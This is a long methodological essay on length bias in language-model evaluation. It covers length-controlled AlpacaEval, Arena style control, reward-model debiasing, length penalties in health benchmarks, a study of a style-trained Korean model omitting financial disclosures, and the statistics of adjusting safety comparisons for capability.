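The main evidence for the adjusted score was that it agreed better with human votes. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across the 38 models on both leaderboards, length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The bootstrap *p*-value for the improvement was 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

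Voters may also favor length, which would make this weaker evidence that the adjustment removes bias. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a silver standard, and AlpacaEval's developers left length uncontrolled in the earlier version partly because they had found similar biases in people. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favorably than answers that were too short.

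So the higher correlation may mean only that voters reward length less than the raw judge did. Suppose voters in the thoroughness example give 0.1 per unit of length. The training's gain in votes is then 1.1, which is closer to the judge's raw 1.2 than to the adjusted 0.25. But if the models on a leaderboard differ mainly in padding, the adjusted scores may match the votes better. The votes don't measure how much of the length effect was deserved in either case.

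A rank correlation across a whole leaderboard is also weak evidence about any single comparison. The 38 models ranged from very weak to very strong, so most pairs would keep their order under any reasonable score. Our analyst is comparing two versions of the same model, which may be close in quality, and the adjustment could put them in the wrong order even with a correlation of 0.98.

The length adjustment reordered the AlpacaEval leaderboard considerably. One GPT-4 model with fairly short answers rose 20 places, and several open models with long answers fell eight. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open-model developers having exploited the judge's length bias. That is plausible, since *From Lists to Emojis* describes how exploiting preferences for particular formats, including long answers, can raise a model's rank on both AlpacaEval and the Arena. But the shift alone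 can't show that developers did this, because an adjustment that wrongly penalized thoroughness would also lower the models that write the most.

### Models that only write long answers

Even if length were pure padding, estimating how a model would do at the baseline's length would require some of the model's responses to be about that long. This is the positivity requirement, and D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) objected in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval never checks whether it is met. If a model always writes more than the baseline does, its win rate at equal length is an extrapolation.

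A "length-controlled" score may hardly control for length when a model's answers are consistently much longer than the baseline's. Suppose they are 1,500 to 2,500 characters longer on every instruction, with a standard deviation of 250. The regression divides the length difference by that standard deviation, which gives 6 to 10, and takes the tanh, which is almost exactly 1 throughout that range. The length term is therefore practically constant, and the regression can't distinguish its effect from the model's general advantage. The safeguard against truncation tends to make the regression attribute this effect to the model rather than to length.

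D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected a failure of this kind in their own results because one model's length-controlled win rate seemed disproportionately high. They had trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to imitate a stronger model's answers. Its responses became 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, which checks answers against known correct ones, its average gain over the course of training was 0.5 points on one set of questions and 2.7 on another.

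They did not test this explanation, and there is at least one other. The stronger model and AlpacaEval's judge were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge may have recognised a style like its own. Great length also doesn't always inflate the adjusted score, since another of their models wrote 12,669 more characters than before and lost 22.3 points. But the objection doesn't depend on this example, because no regression can supply comparisons missing from the data. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when there is too little overlap.

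### Prompts that need long answers

A single slope for length also assumes that length matters in the same way on every prompt. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that the preferred length depends on the prompt. They suggest that someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old may want a long answer, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a short one.

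Bu and colleagues studied reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score responses and then used to train other models. On a question-answering dataset, an ordinary reward model matched human choices 62.2% of the time. The figure was 59.1% for a model trained on data balanced for length, and 57.9% for one that learned separate scores for length and quality, then discarded the length score. Their own model, which learns from each prompt how much length should count, matched human choices 63.2% of the time, although its scores had almost no overall correlation with length.

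They also report that removing the length preference more than doubled the error rate on what they call length-sensitive data, from 19% to about 45%. But they counted a comparison as length-sensitive if people had chosen the longer response, so any method that stopped favoring long responses was bound to do worse there, which makes the figure less informative than it looks. The drop in overall accuracy doesn't have this problem, but accuracy was also measured against human choices, and some of the lost agreement may have been agreement with a human bias. With two other base models, the prompt-dependent model no longer did better than the ordinary one, though it still beat the other corrections.

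Better evidence of overcorrection comes from questions with known answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models preferred correct answers to incorrect ones on grade-school math problems. The correct answer was either concise, at about 171 words, or verbose, at about 477. An older reward model did better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long responses, did worse when it was verbose, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer. A human preference for length can't explain this result, because which answer is correct doesn't depend on human judgment.

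Some length is waste, but cutting length without regard to quality can make responses worse. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, trained two models on open-ended tasks with different rewards for brevity. When they gave a brevity bonus only to responses that already scored above average for their prompt, output was about 32% shorter than with no bonus, and the models kept 98% to 102% of the quality gain from training. Two methods that mixed length into the reward kept only 68% to 76% of the gain at similar lengths. A model judge scored two of the three benchmarks, but any bias toward long answers would have counted against the shorter ones.

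### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

LMSYS, the group that ran Arena, introduced an adjustment like AlpacaEval's for human votes. Leaderboards like Arena typically use a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a strength and predicts each vote from the difference between two strengths. *Style control* adds the differences in length and formatting between the two responses as predictors. *Does style matter?* (2024), which announced the method, reported that the ranking changed after controlling for length and markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold text. It found that length was the dominant style factor and that formatting had secondary effects.

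This doesn't prove that voters are biased towards length, because the length coefficient in a regression of votes mixes a preference for long answers with a preference for thorough ones, as the judge's does. Style control also estimates one coefficient per style feature for the whole leaderboard, while AlpacaEval fits a length coefficient for each model. A model that always writes long answers is therefore less of a problem for style control, because votes on other models also help estimate the coefficient. But this assumes that an extra paragraph is worth the same whichever model writes it.

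In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added controls for emoji count and for how positive a response sounds. Connor Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis was observational and that positive sentiment might be correlated with better answers. The same caution applies to length. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, lists response length, markdown and loading time as confounding factors. In a comparison of models they are mostly mediators, since the choice of model comes first and affects all three. Like length, loading time may be related to answer quality, because a model that reasons for longer may respond later and better.

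Arena-Hard-v2 applies the idea to a model judge. It tests models on difficult prompts and creative writing, and can optionally control for length and markdown when converting the judge's verdicts into scores. Weng and colleagues used the benchmark and reported each model's average response length alongside its score. Readers can therefore see how training changed both without relying on an estimate of how much length affects the score.

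### Length penalties in health benchmarks

Health benchmarks often score an answer against a rubric, a list of things a good answer should or shouldn't contain. A longer answer has more chances to satisfy the rubric, so *HealthBench Professional*, a 2026 benchmark built from real clinician chats, penalizes long responses. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on the benchmark, says the penalty is based on an assumption that shorter answers may be better because they are more desirable to read and denser in information. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark adjusts each grade for length before averaging the grades.

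A penalty like this changes the outcome from the quality of an answer to its quality minus a deduction for length, whereas the adjustments above compare responses at equal length. In the thoroughness example, a penalty of *p* per unit of length turns the raw gain of 1.2 into 1.2 − *p*. With *p* = 0.2, the penalty cancels the judge's bias, leaving the true gain. A higher *p* must reflect something besides that bias, such as the reader's time. A benchmark's designers can reasonably decide to deduct for that, but the size of the penalty is then a value judgment, and it can determine which method wins.

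Adjusting for length reversed the ranking in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (Heo, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared two ways of training a medical model with rubrics. In one, a judge marked each criterion separately and the reward combined the marks. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score. On *HealthBench Professional*, separate marking led by 68.3 to 64.1 before the adjustment and trailed by 44.6 to 53.5 after it. On *HealthBench Hard*, a related benchmark, it led by 56.2 to 50.5 before the adjustment and trailed by 3.8 to 31.9 after it.

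Separate marking roughly doubled the length of the final answers and raised the share of desirable criteria that responses met during training from 72.9% to 89.6%. Heo and colleagues think the judge's single score may stop rising once further points no longer change its overall impression, while separate marking rewards every point. If so, much of the extra length came from extra content, as in the thoroughness example. A busy clinician might not want that content, and Heo and colleagues chose the single score. They trained most configurations only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but differences this large probably aren't.

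Penalizing length also changes how developers build their systems. *MDIA* reports a mean rubric score of 0.47 for answers under 2,000 characters, 0.68 for those of 2,000 to 3,000 and 0.71 for those of 4,000 to 5,000. Beyond 5,000, the penalty outweighed the extra rubric points. The developers told their system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters by cutting filler, and never to drop drug doses, score thresholds or warning signs. The average answer shrank from 4,383 characters to 2,789. If the instruction worked as intended, the penalty led the developers to remove padding and keep content, which adjusting scores afterward cannot do.

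*MindEval* (2025), a benchmark of mental health support, includes an optional rule that the judge lowers all its ratings if more than 10% of the model's turns contain more than four sentences. When the researchers told the models about the limit, scores returned to roughly their usual distribution. The models could evidently give good support in short turns, but adjusting the scores of their long turns would have given only a guess at how well they could do so.

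Some evaluators keep the unadjusted score as the main result and use length adjustment as a check. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* does this, and describes its length slope as a mixture of length and content. Adjustment didn't change the ranking of ten systems on real laboratory reports, but on simpler scenarios it moved the second-place system below the fourth-place one. A ranking that stays the same even under an excessive adjustment is fairly secure, but if the ranking changes, the check doesn't show which version is right.

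### When a length-adjusted score is the right one

These scores answer different questions, and a method can win on one and lose on another without any contradiction.

| Score | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Raw win rate or vote share | Which response does this judge or voter prefer as written? |
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Which would the judge prefer if the model wrote as much as the baseline, assuming that nothing else links length to preference? |
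| Style control (Arena, SEAL Showdown, Arena-Hard-v2) | Which model would win if the two responses had the same length and formatting, under the same assumption? |
| *HealthBench Professional*, adjusted | How good is the response after a charge for its length? |
| *MindEval* with the length rule | How good is the support, if long turns count as a fault? |

None of them directly measures how much the training improved the responses, which is probably what our analyst cares about most. The raw win rate includes the judge's bias, and the length-adjusted one may exclude some of the improvement.

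A regression adjustment is still the right choice in some cases, and it works best when she has good reason to think that the extra length is padding. For example, the new version may repeat the question and add a summary to every answer without changing the substance. She can check this by reading a sample of responses, and she will learn more about the source of the length that way than from the regression. Both versions also need to produce responses of similar length on similar prompts, so that she doesn't have to extrapolate.

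If a product limits the length of responses, it's better to impose that limit and judge the resulting responses than to adjust for observed length. An evaluator who only wants to account for reading time or computing cost can subtract a length penalty chosen and stated beforehand. She shouldn't take the penalty from the regression, because the coefficient on length may mostly reflect the credit judges give for thoroughness.

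A public leaderboard has a further reason to adjust for length, because developers will optimise for whatever raises their models' rankings. If the raw ranking would encourage them to pad responses, a length-adjusted ranking may be worth publishing even if it underrates some thorough models. This reason doesn't apply to a team privately comparing two versions of its own model, because the comparison doesn't affect other developers' incentives.

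## Setting length by instruction instead of adjusting for it

An evaluator can also control length by telling each model how long its answer should be. Because the evaluator chooses this length in advance, it doesn't depend on how much the prompt requires or how much content the model can provide, as observed length partly does. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Hyojung Han tried both adjusting for length and setting it by instruction on the same question, and got very different results.

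### Shorter answers with fewer warnings

Han trained Qwen3.8-27B to answer in a plainer Korean style, with few lists or headings and much less text. On 637 general prompts, the median response shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152.

The model began to leave out financial warnings, though the training objective didn't mention them. Korean industry rules call for certain disclosures when a firm recommends securities, such as the risk of losing principal and the lack of deposit insurance. Han gave both versions of the model 48 prompts about securities and searched the answers for the required language with two pattern-matching detectors, a strict one that looked for wording close to the rules and a loose one that accepted more variants. Style training lowered the disclosure rate by 21.83 points on the strict detector (interval 17.25 to 26.44) and by 22.25 on the loose one (17.94 to 26.56).

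These figures measure detected wording, not legal compliance, and nobody has checked either detector against human readers. When the loose detector found a disclosure, the strict one also found it in 68% of cases for the original model but only 44% for the style-trained one. Both detectors nonetheless show a drop of about 22 points, which is reassuring.

Han regressed disclosure on model version, with log length as a covariate, to see whether shorter answers explained the drop. The coefficient on style training changed sign, as if the training had made the model more likely to disclose at any given length. Han rejected this result as over-adjustment because length is a post-treatment variable.

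The paper doesn't investigate the reversal further, but a hidden common cause could have produced it. Either version may give a longer answer and more warnings when the question is about a complicated, risky product. As in the search example, answers of equal length would then come from different kinds of questions, and the style-trained version's answers would be to questions that called for more warnings. This difference in questions could outweigh a real loss of disclosures.

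Poor overlap is another possible explanation, since the two versions may rarely write answers of the same length.

### Four assigned lengths

In the replacement design, Han put a neutral length instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. The target was 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. Three versions of the model answered 192 prompts at each target: the original, the style-trained one, and one Han had trained further to make disclosures. The rules required no disclosure for 32 prompts. The other 160 yielded 608 prompt-rule pairs for each combination of version and target.

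Models often miss such targets. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* reports that fine-tuned models consistently struggle to follow explicit length instructions. In Han's experiment, when the target was 800 characters, the median answer was 1,062 characters for the original model and 620 for the compliance-trained model.

Correcting for these misses by comparing answers of the same actual length would bring back the original problem. Suppose the target is 400 characters and both versions of the model make disclosures on 20% of simple questions and 60% of demanding ones. The original model writes 300 characters on simple questions and 500 on demanding ones, while the style-trained model writes 200 and 300. Comparing only the 300-character answers would compare the original model on simple questions with the style-trained model on demanding ones,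 giving the style-trained model a false lead of 40 percentage points. With equal numbers of each kind of question, comparing all the answers written for the 400-character target correctly gives 40% for both versions.

Han therefore analysed the answers by assigned length. Medical researchers call this an *intention-to-treat* analysis, because it compares patients by assigned treatment, whether or not they took it. The table shows the style-trained model's disclosure rate minus the original model's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

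| Assigned length | Loose detector | Strict detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | −1.97 (−4.12 to +0.16) | −0.99 (−2.66 to +0.66) |
| 200 characters | +0.66 (−1.62 to +2.88) | −0.33 (−2.30 to +1.62) |
| 400 characters | −5.10 (−7.80 to −2.45) | −3.29 (−5.28 to −1.31) |
| 800 characters | −5.26 (−8.37 to −2.20) | −4.44 (−7.00 to −1.97) |

A gap of 3 to 5 points remains at the two longer targets, but the gap at the two shorter ones is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

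The compliance-trained model disclosed 59.7 to 82.1 points more often than the original, depending on the length target and the detector. The smallest difference, on the loose detector at 100 characters, has an interval of 54.7 to 64.5. So short answers have room for disclosures, and compliance training can't have worked by making answers longer.

### Why length may not be the mediator

Han concludes that length is *sufficient* to reproduce most of the 22-point gap, but that the experiment doesn't identify length as the mediator. In other words, asking the original model for short answers costs it most of the disclosures that style training cost. Style training may still have removed them in some other way. For example, it may have taught the model a conversational register that happens to be brief and to contain few warnings:

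style training → conversational register → shorter answers

style training → conversational register → fewer disclosures

In this graph, length has no effect on disclosure. But the evaluator controls only the instruction, which can change more than length. A request for 800 characters might make the style-trained model write more formally and bring back its warnings, and a request for 100 might make the original model write more casually. The gap between the versions would then shrink under either instruction, as it did in the experiment.

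The two sets of figures are also not perfectly comparable, because the 22-point gap comes from 48 prompts and the smaller gaps from the expanded set of 192. The gaps at 100 and 200 characters may be small partly because the original model makes few disclosures in such short answers, which limits how far the number can fall. Length may also account for part of the remaining 3 to 5 points if the style-trained model wrote less than the original model at the same target, as the compliance-trained model did at 800 characters.

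None of this changes the total effect. A company that deploys the style-trained model without a length instruction should still expect a drop of about 22 points on prompts like the original 48.

A more basic doubt is whether the right models produced the answers. In the study's other main test, Han's software confirmed which model the server was running before it recorded any data. An earlier version of the paper claimed that this check also covered the disclosure runs. The current version withdraws that claim and says that the models' identity in those runs is unverified and can no longer be checked. The doubt matters most for the small gaps, because using one model for both versions by mistake would also produce a gap close to zero. The gaps at 400 and 800 characters suggest that this didn't happen throughout, but the experiment needs repeating with the check in place.

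### Instruction, truncation, padding and rewriting

An instruction is one of several ways to change length, and each way can change something else as well.

| Method | What else it can change |
|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | Which points the model includes, and its tone and format |
| Truncation | Removes whatever comes late in the answer |
| Padding | Makes the text repetitive, and sometimes adds information |
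| Rewriting by another model | Content, spelling, tone and formatting |

Length instructions are the best choice for measuring how a model performs under a length limit, because the model can plan a complete answer that fits. They are less suitable for isolating a judge's reaction to length, because a model told to write less also changes what it includes. The concise and verbose prompts used to test AlpacaEval have the same drawback.

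Truncation lets the evaluator control length precisely, but the content of an answer varies from beginning to end. Han kept the token limit high in the disclosure experiment because cutting off an answer could remove a disclosure at the end of a sentence and create the loss being studied.

Another part of Han's study shows how much truncation can remove. Han wanted to know whether short training examples alone would change how the model handled ambiguous social questions. The style-trained model had learned from rewritten answers with a median length of 143 characters, compared with 1,076 for the unedited answers. Han cut each unedited answer at the end of a sentence, as close as possible to the length of its rewritten counterpart, then trained another version of the model on these shortened answers. The median difference in length between the paired answers was 16 characters.

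But the cut answers were also much less cautious. The share containing hedges fell from 51.5% to 23.5%, and the share containing clarifying questions fell from 33.7% to 8.7%. The unedited answers tended to state a position at the start and qualify it later, so truncation kept the position and removed the qualifications. A difference between models trained on the full and the cut answers could therefore come from either length or caution.

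The short examples didn't make the model write short answers. Its median response was about 1,300 characters, almost the same as when it learned from the uncut text.

Han then wrote a set of short training answers that kept the hedges and questions. These did shorten the model's responses, to a median of 195 characters, but they introduced another difference, because about 15% of them ended on a question, compared with 3% of the style-rewritten answers. Results on the social questions also varied so much across three training runs on the new answers that Han couldn't say which feature mattered.

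Padding loses no content because the original text stays in place. But it makes an answer more tedious, and a judge may be right to mark it down for that. When a language model does the lengthening, it may also add facts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the original sentence says that exercise helps the heart and muscles and relieves stress. The lengthened version is wordier, but it also adds information about jogging, cycling, 30 minutes a day and cortisol.

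### Response pairs that isolate length or content

Some researchers use rewriting to create *counterfactual pairs*, in which two responses differ in only one respect. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) used such pairs to train reward models to ignore length. They started with 50,000 pairs of responses and had GPT-4o-mini write two kinds of variants. *Content-fixed* variants keep a response's meaning but change its length, for example by adding filler or cutting repeated sentences. *Length-fixed* variants keep the length roughly constant but change the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information.

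Kim and colleagues first used the content-fixed variants to look for length bias. A reward model scored each original pair, then scored it again with one response made longer or shorter. They counted a pair as length-biased if the model's preference reversed in more than half of these comparisons, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%). They had sampled only pairs in which the preferred response was longer, so this result doesn't mean that length determines almost half of all preferences.

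A reversal also isn't always a sign of bias, because the reward model should score a shortened response lower if it lost something useful. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier to discard variants that changed the meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of the content-fixed ones. Either GPT-4o-mini was very good at preserving meaning or the classifier was too lenient.

They then trained reward models on the pairs whose preference had reversed, with the new preference as the correct answer, and on length-fixed pairs, with the original response as the better one. They tested the models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a clearly shorter response. One reward model matched these votes 24.9% of the time before the training and 49.3% afterwards.

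That is a large reduction in length bias, but random guessing would score 50%. The same model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better of two responses, rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The new scores are more balanced across categories, as Kim and colleagues say, but all of them lie between 49% and 53%. The training seems to have removed the preference for length without teaching the reward model much about quality.

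The results were better when the reward models were used to train language models. A language model trained on the corrected reward model wrote responses 45% shorter on average than one trained on the original. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and its raw win rate from 28.5% to 32.6%. The raw figure is more convincing because it rose even though the responses were shorter. A reward model that is poor at recognising quality may still be useful if it no longer rewards padding.

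### Rewriting twice

Several methods check rewrites before relying on them. *DynaCF* (2026), which trains reward models with shortened responses, discards a rewrite that shares too few tokens with the original or, for some kinds of text, changes the numbers. *RewardExplainer* (2026) has two language models score rewrites from 1 to 10 on how well they change the intended feature and preserve everything else. These checks can catch bad rewrites but can miss small changes. *VoirDire* (2026), which combines several judges' scores, therefore allows for errors in rewrites that have passed its checks, including accidental changes to the quality being measured.

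In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for imperfect rewrites by rewriting each response twice. To measure the effect of length on a long response, they have a model shorten it and then lengthen the shortened version. They compare the two rewrites and leave out the original.

Suppose the rewriter also fixes typos and tidies the formatting, which adds *r* to the score whether it is shortening or lengthening. Let *S*(long) and *S*(short) be the scores of perfect long and short versions. Comparing the original with one rewrite gives

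*S*(long) − [*S*(short) + *r*] = effect of length − *r*

while comparing the two rewrites gives

[*S*(long) + *r*] − [*S*(short) + *r*] = effect of length

The side effects cancel because both texts have been through the rewriter.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews by adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter shouldn't affect a reward model's score, but typos should. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Judging by this rewrite alone, starting with a vowel would seem to lower the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score was still −5.6, so the double-rewrite estimate was zero. Across all the reviews, adding more typos made the single-rewrite estimate increasingly wrong, while the double-rewrite estimate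 stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues then applied the method to several leading reward models. Simply comparing the scores of long and short responses gave much larger length effects than rewriting twice did, and they suggest that apparent length bias may be mainly an artefact of that comparison. The regression in the thoroughness example overstated the effect of length in the same way.

The cancellation assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whatever the value of the feature under study. The first assumption is reasonable for typos but doubtful for length, because lengthening tends to add content and shortening tends to remove it. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o had to lengthen a list of the advantages of SSDs without changing anything else, but it added an explanation of what "smaller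 form factors" meant. The score rose from 0.134 to 0.174, then fell to 0.163 when GPT-4o shortened the answer again. The double rewrite reduced the apparent effect of length from 0.040 to 0.010, but even the 0.010 may include some credit for the explanation.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites to test reward models and model judges for several biases, and found that the models preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. They argue that this rate should be compared with how often people prefer that version, rather than with 50%, so they also collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. The model judges differed most from people on length and vagueness. Like the Arena votes, though, the human judgments don't distinguish a preference for extra words from a preference for extra facts.

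Even an imperfect rewrite can help an analyst compare two training methods. In the thoroughness example, the new training added one unit of length and the raw gain was 1.2. With perfect rewrites, the analyst would measure the judge's bias toward length as 0.2 per unit and subtract it to get the true gain of 1. If the rewriter also added content worth 0.3 with every unit of length, she would estimate the bias at 0.5 and the gain at 0.7. That is too low, but much closer to the true gain than the 0.25 she got by adjusting for observed length.

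## Controlling for capability when comparing model safety

Evaluators can't set a finished model's capability by instruction, as they can with response length, so researchers who compare the safety of different models often adjust for capability statistically.

Suppose a research group has 20 models from several developers. The treatment is the amount of safety training each model received, and the outcome is how often it behaves safely in a set of test situations. The group also has a capability score for each finished model, based on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models with more safety training behave more safely, but they also have higher capability scores. Whether to adjust for those scores depends on why capability is associated with safety training and safe behavior.

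### Three graphs for one capability score

Capability may be a confounder. A *base model* is the model a developer has after training on a large body of text and before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests. Developers may give their strongest base models the most safety training, and strong models may also behave more safely for other reasons, such as understanding instructions better:

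safety training ← base model's capability → safe behaviour

The raw comparison then overstates the effect of the training, and adjusting for base capability corrects this. If stronger models behave *less* safely, perhaps because they can finish harmful tasks that weaker ones can't, the raw comparison understates the effect. As in the earlier linear model, the bias is the product of the two arrows' strengths.

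Capability may instead be a mediator. Suppose safety training teaches a model to recognise danger, such as an email that tries to trick it into forwarding a password, and this skill also raises its capability score:

safety training → recognising danger → safe behaviour

Adjusting for the score now removes some of what the training achieved, so the adjusted estimate is lower than the total effect. But if the training makes a model better at using tools, and this helps it complete harmful tasks, adjusting removes that harm from the estimate and makes the training look safer than it is.

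Finally, the capability score may be a collider. Safety training can raise or lower a model's final score, and so can compute, the amount of calculation that went into training the base model. Compute may also affect behaviour in ways the score doesn't capture:

safety training → final capability score ← compute → safe behaviour

If developers didn't choose the amount of safety training according to compute, compute doesn't bias the raw comparison, but adjusting for the capability score introduces a bias. Suppose safety training lowers a model's score by a few points. If a safety-trained model and one without safety training have the same final score, the safety-trained one probably had more compute. If compute also makes behaviour safer, the adjusted estimate of the training's effect includes the effect of the extra compute. Since more compute generally raises the score, the direction of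 the bias depends on whether safety training raises or lowers the score and whether compute makes behaviour more or less safe.

| Safety training | More compute makes behaviour | Adjusted estimate of the training's effect |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the score | Safer | Too low |
| Lowers the score | Safer | Too high |
| Raises the score | Less safe | Too high |
| Lowers the score | Less safe | Too low |

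The size of the bias follows the earlier formula for a hidden common cause, with compute as that cause.

Filtering by capability can cause the same problem, but the bias depends on how the effects of safety training and compute combine. Suppose a comparison includes only models that pass a capability threshold, and low- and high-compute models are equally common with and without safety training. Without safety training, 40% of low-compute models and 80% of high-compute models pass. If safety training halves both rates, to 20% and 40%, two thirds of the passing models have high compute with or without safety training, so the filter causes no bias. If it instead lowers both rates by 30 percentage points, to 10% and 50%, high-compute models make up 83% of the safety-trained models that pass but only 67% of the other passing models. *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*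 shows that selecting on one value of a collider causes no bias if its two causes are independent and their effects on the probability of that value multiply.

A real set of models may fit all three graphs at once, so adjusting for the final score may reduce confounding but also cause the other two errors.

### One partial correlation, three conclusions

Researchers who compare models often report a *partial correlation*, which is the correlation between two variables after a linear adjustment of both for a third. With *S* for safety training, *O* for the outcome and *C* for capability, it is

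*r*(*S*, *O* given *C*) = [*r*(*S*, *O*) − *r*(*C*, *S*) · *r*(*C*, *O*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*C*, *S*)²)(1 − *r*(*C*, *O*)²)]

The numerator subtracts the association that capability could account for. The denominator rescales the result to the variation that remains in *S* and *O* after adjusting for capability.

Suppose safety training has a correlation of 0.5 with safe behaviour and 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.6 with safe behaviour. The partial correlation between safety training and safe behaviour, controlling for capability, is then (0.5 − 0.8 × 0.6) / (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.48 ≈ 0.04. We can't conclude from this alone that safety training does almost nothing once we account for capability.

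But the result is 0.04 whether capability is a confounder or a mediator, because the two are statistically identical, as *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000) points out. In this example, a collider can also produce the same numbers. The table gives effects in standard deviations of behaviour per standard deviation of safety training.

| Role of the capability score | Total effect of safety training | What the adjustment did |
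|---|---|---|
| Confounder | 0.06 | Removed a spurious association |
| Mediator | 0.50, of which 0.44 goes through capability | Removed most of a real effect |
| Collider | 0.50, none of it through capability | Added a spurious negative association |

(The first effect is 0.06 and not 0.04 because a regression coefficient and a partial correlation use different scales. The collider row assumes that compute has an effect of 0.5 on the capability score and 0.4 on behaviour.)

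A developer who stopped doing safety training would lose very little in the first case and a great deal in the other two.

Even when capability is a confounder, adjusting for an imperfect measure of it leaves some confounding behind. Suppose safety training has no effect on behaviour, and the two have a correlation of 0.48 only because true capability has a correlation of 0.8 with training and 0.6 with behaviour. Adjusting for true capability would bring the correlation to zero. If a fifth of the variance in the capability score is noise, the adjusted correlation is still 0.16, so the training appears to have a modest benefit.

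Twenty models are also too few to estimate a partial correlation precisely. The standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.42 to +0.49 around the estimate of 0.04, so the group couldn't rule out a substantial association in either direction.

### The case for checking capability

Researchers should still take capability into account. A developer can often raise a model's score on a "safety" benchmark just by making the model bigger, and then present the result as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) set out to measure how many safety benchmarks allow this.

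To give each model a capability score, they collected results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that varied most across models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation among 26 chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety benchmark, with the safety benchmarks scored so that higher meant safer.

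| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
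| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68. Ren and colleagues count correlations below 0.40 as low and conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability and training compute. The models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are now old, so individual correlations may have changed.

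They aim to identify what they call differential safety progress, meaning improvements in safety beyond what general capability would bring anyway. This is a sensible aim for people deciding which research to fund. If a problem disappears as models get bigger, funders may do better to support work on one that doesn't.

Capability could be a mediator, in which case a benchmark score that rises with capability reflects a real improvement in safety. This wouldn't refute Ren and colleagues, who ask what a benchmark measures and don't estimate the effect of any training method. If better reasoning makes models more truthful, for example, a high TruthfulQA score is good for users, but it doesn't show that the developer found a safety technique, since any larger model might get the same score.

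A safety benchmark whose scores correlate strongly with capability could still measure a separate property that capability happens to improve. Taller people tend to weigh more, for example, but a bathroom scale measures weight, not height. Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation indicates that a benchmark likely measures capability instead of a distinct safety property, but they also allow for a separate property when they say that it will probably improve as models become more capable. A correlation of 0.8 across models also does not show that 80% of the gain from a particular safety method comes from capability. To investigate the source of that gain, the method's developers would have to compare the same model with and without the method.

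Other evidence does suggest that some safety benchmarks are mislabelled. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This fits Ren and colleagues' earlier finding that scores on BBQ questions with enough context to settle the answer correlated with capability at 0.77. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias measure that companies report with new models.

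They also found that benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, sometimes correlated more strongly with each other than benchmarks on the same subject did. Some of the correlation between safety and capability scores may therefore come from the test format, because a model that is good at multiple choice may do well on both kinds of benchmark.

A better-designed benchmark can sometimes make adjusting for capability unnecessary. Calibration, for example, is a safety property, and a calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it says it is 90% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of prediction error, combines miscalibration with inaccuracy. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time has a Brier score of 0.09, while a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time has a score of 0.24. Lower is better, so the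 second model looks worse, although both are perfectly calibrated. A benchmark that measured only calibration error would give both models a score of zero, without any adjustment for capability.

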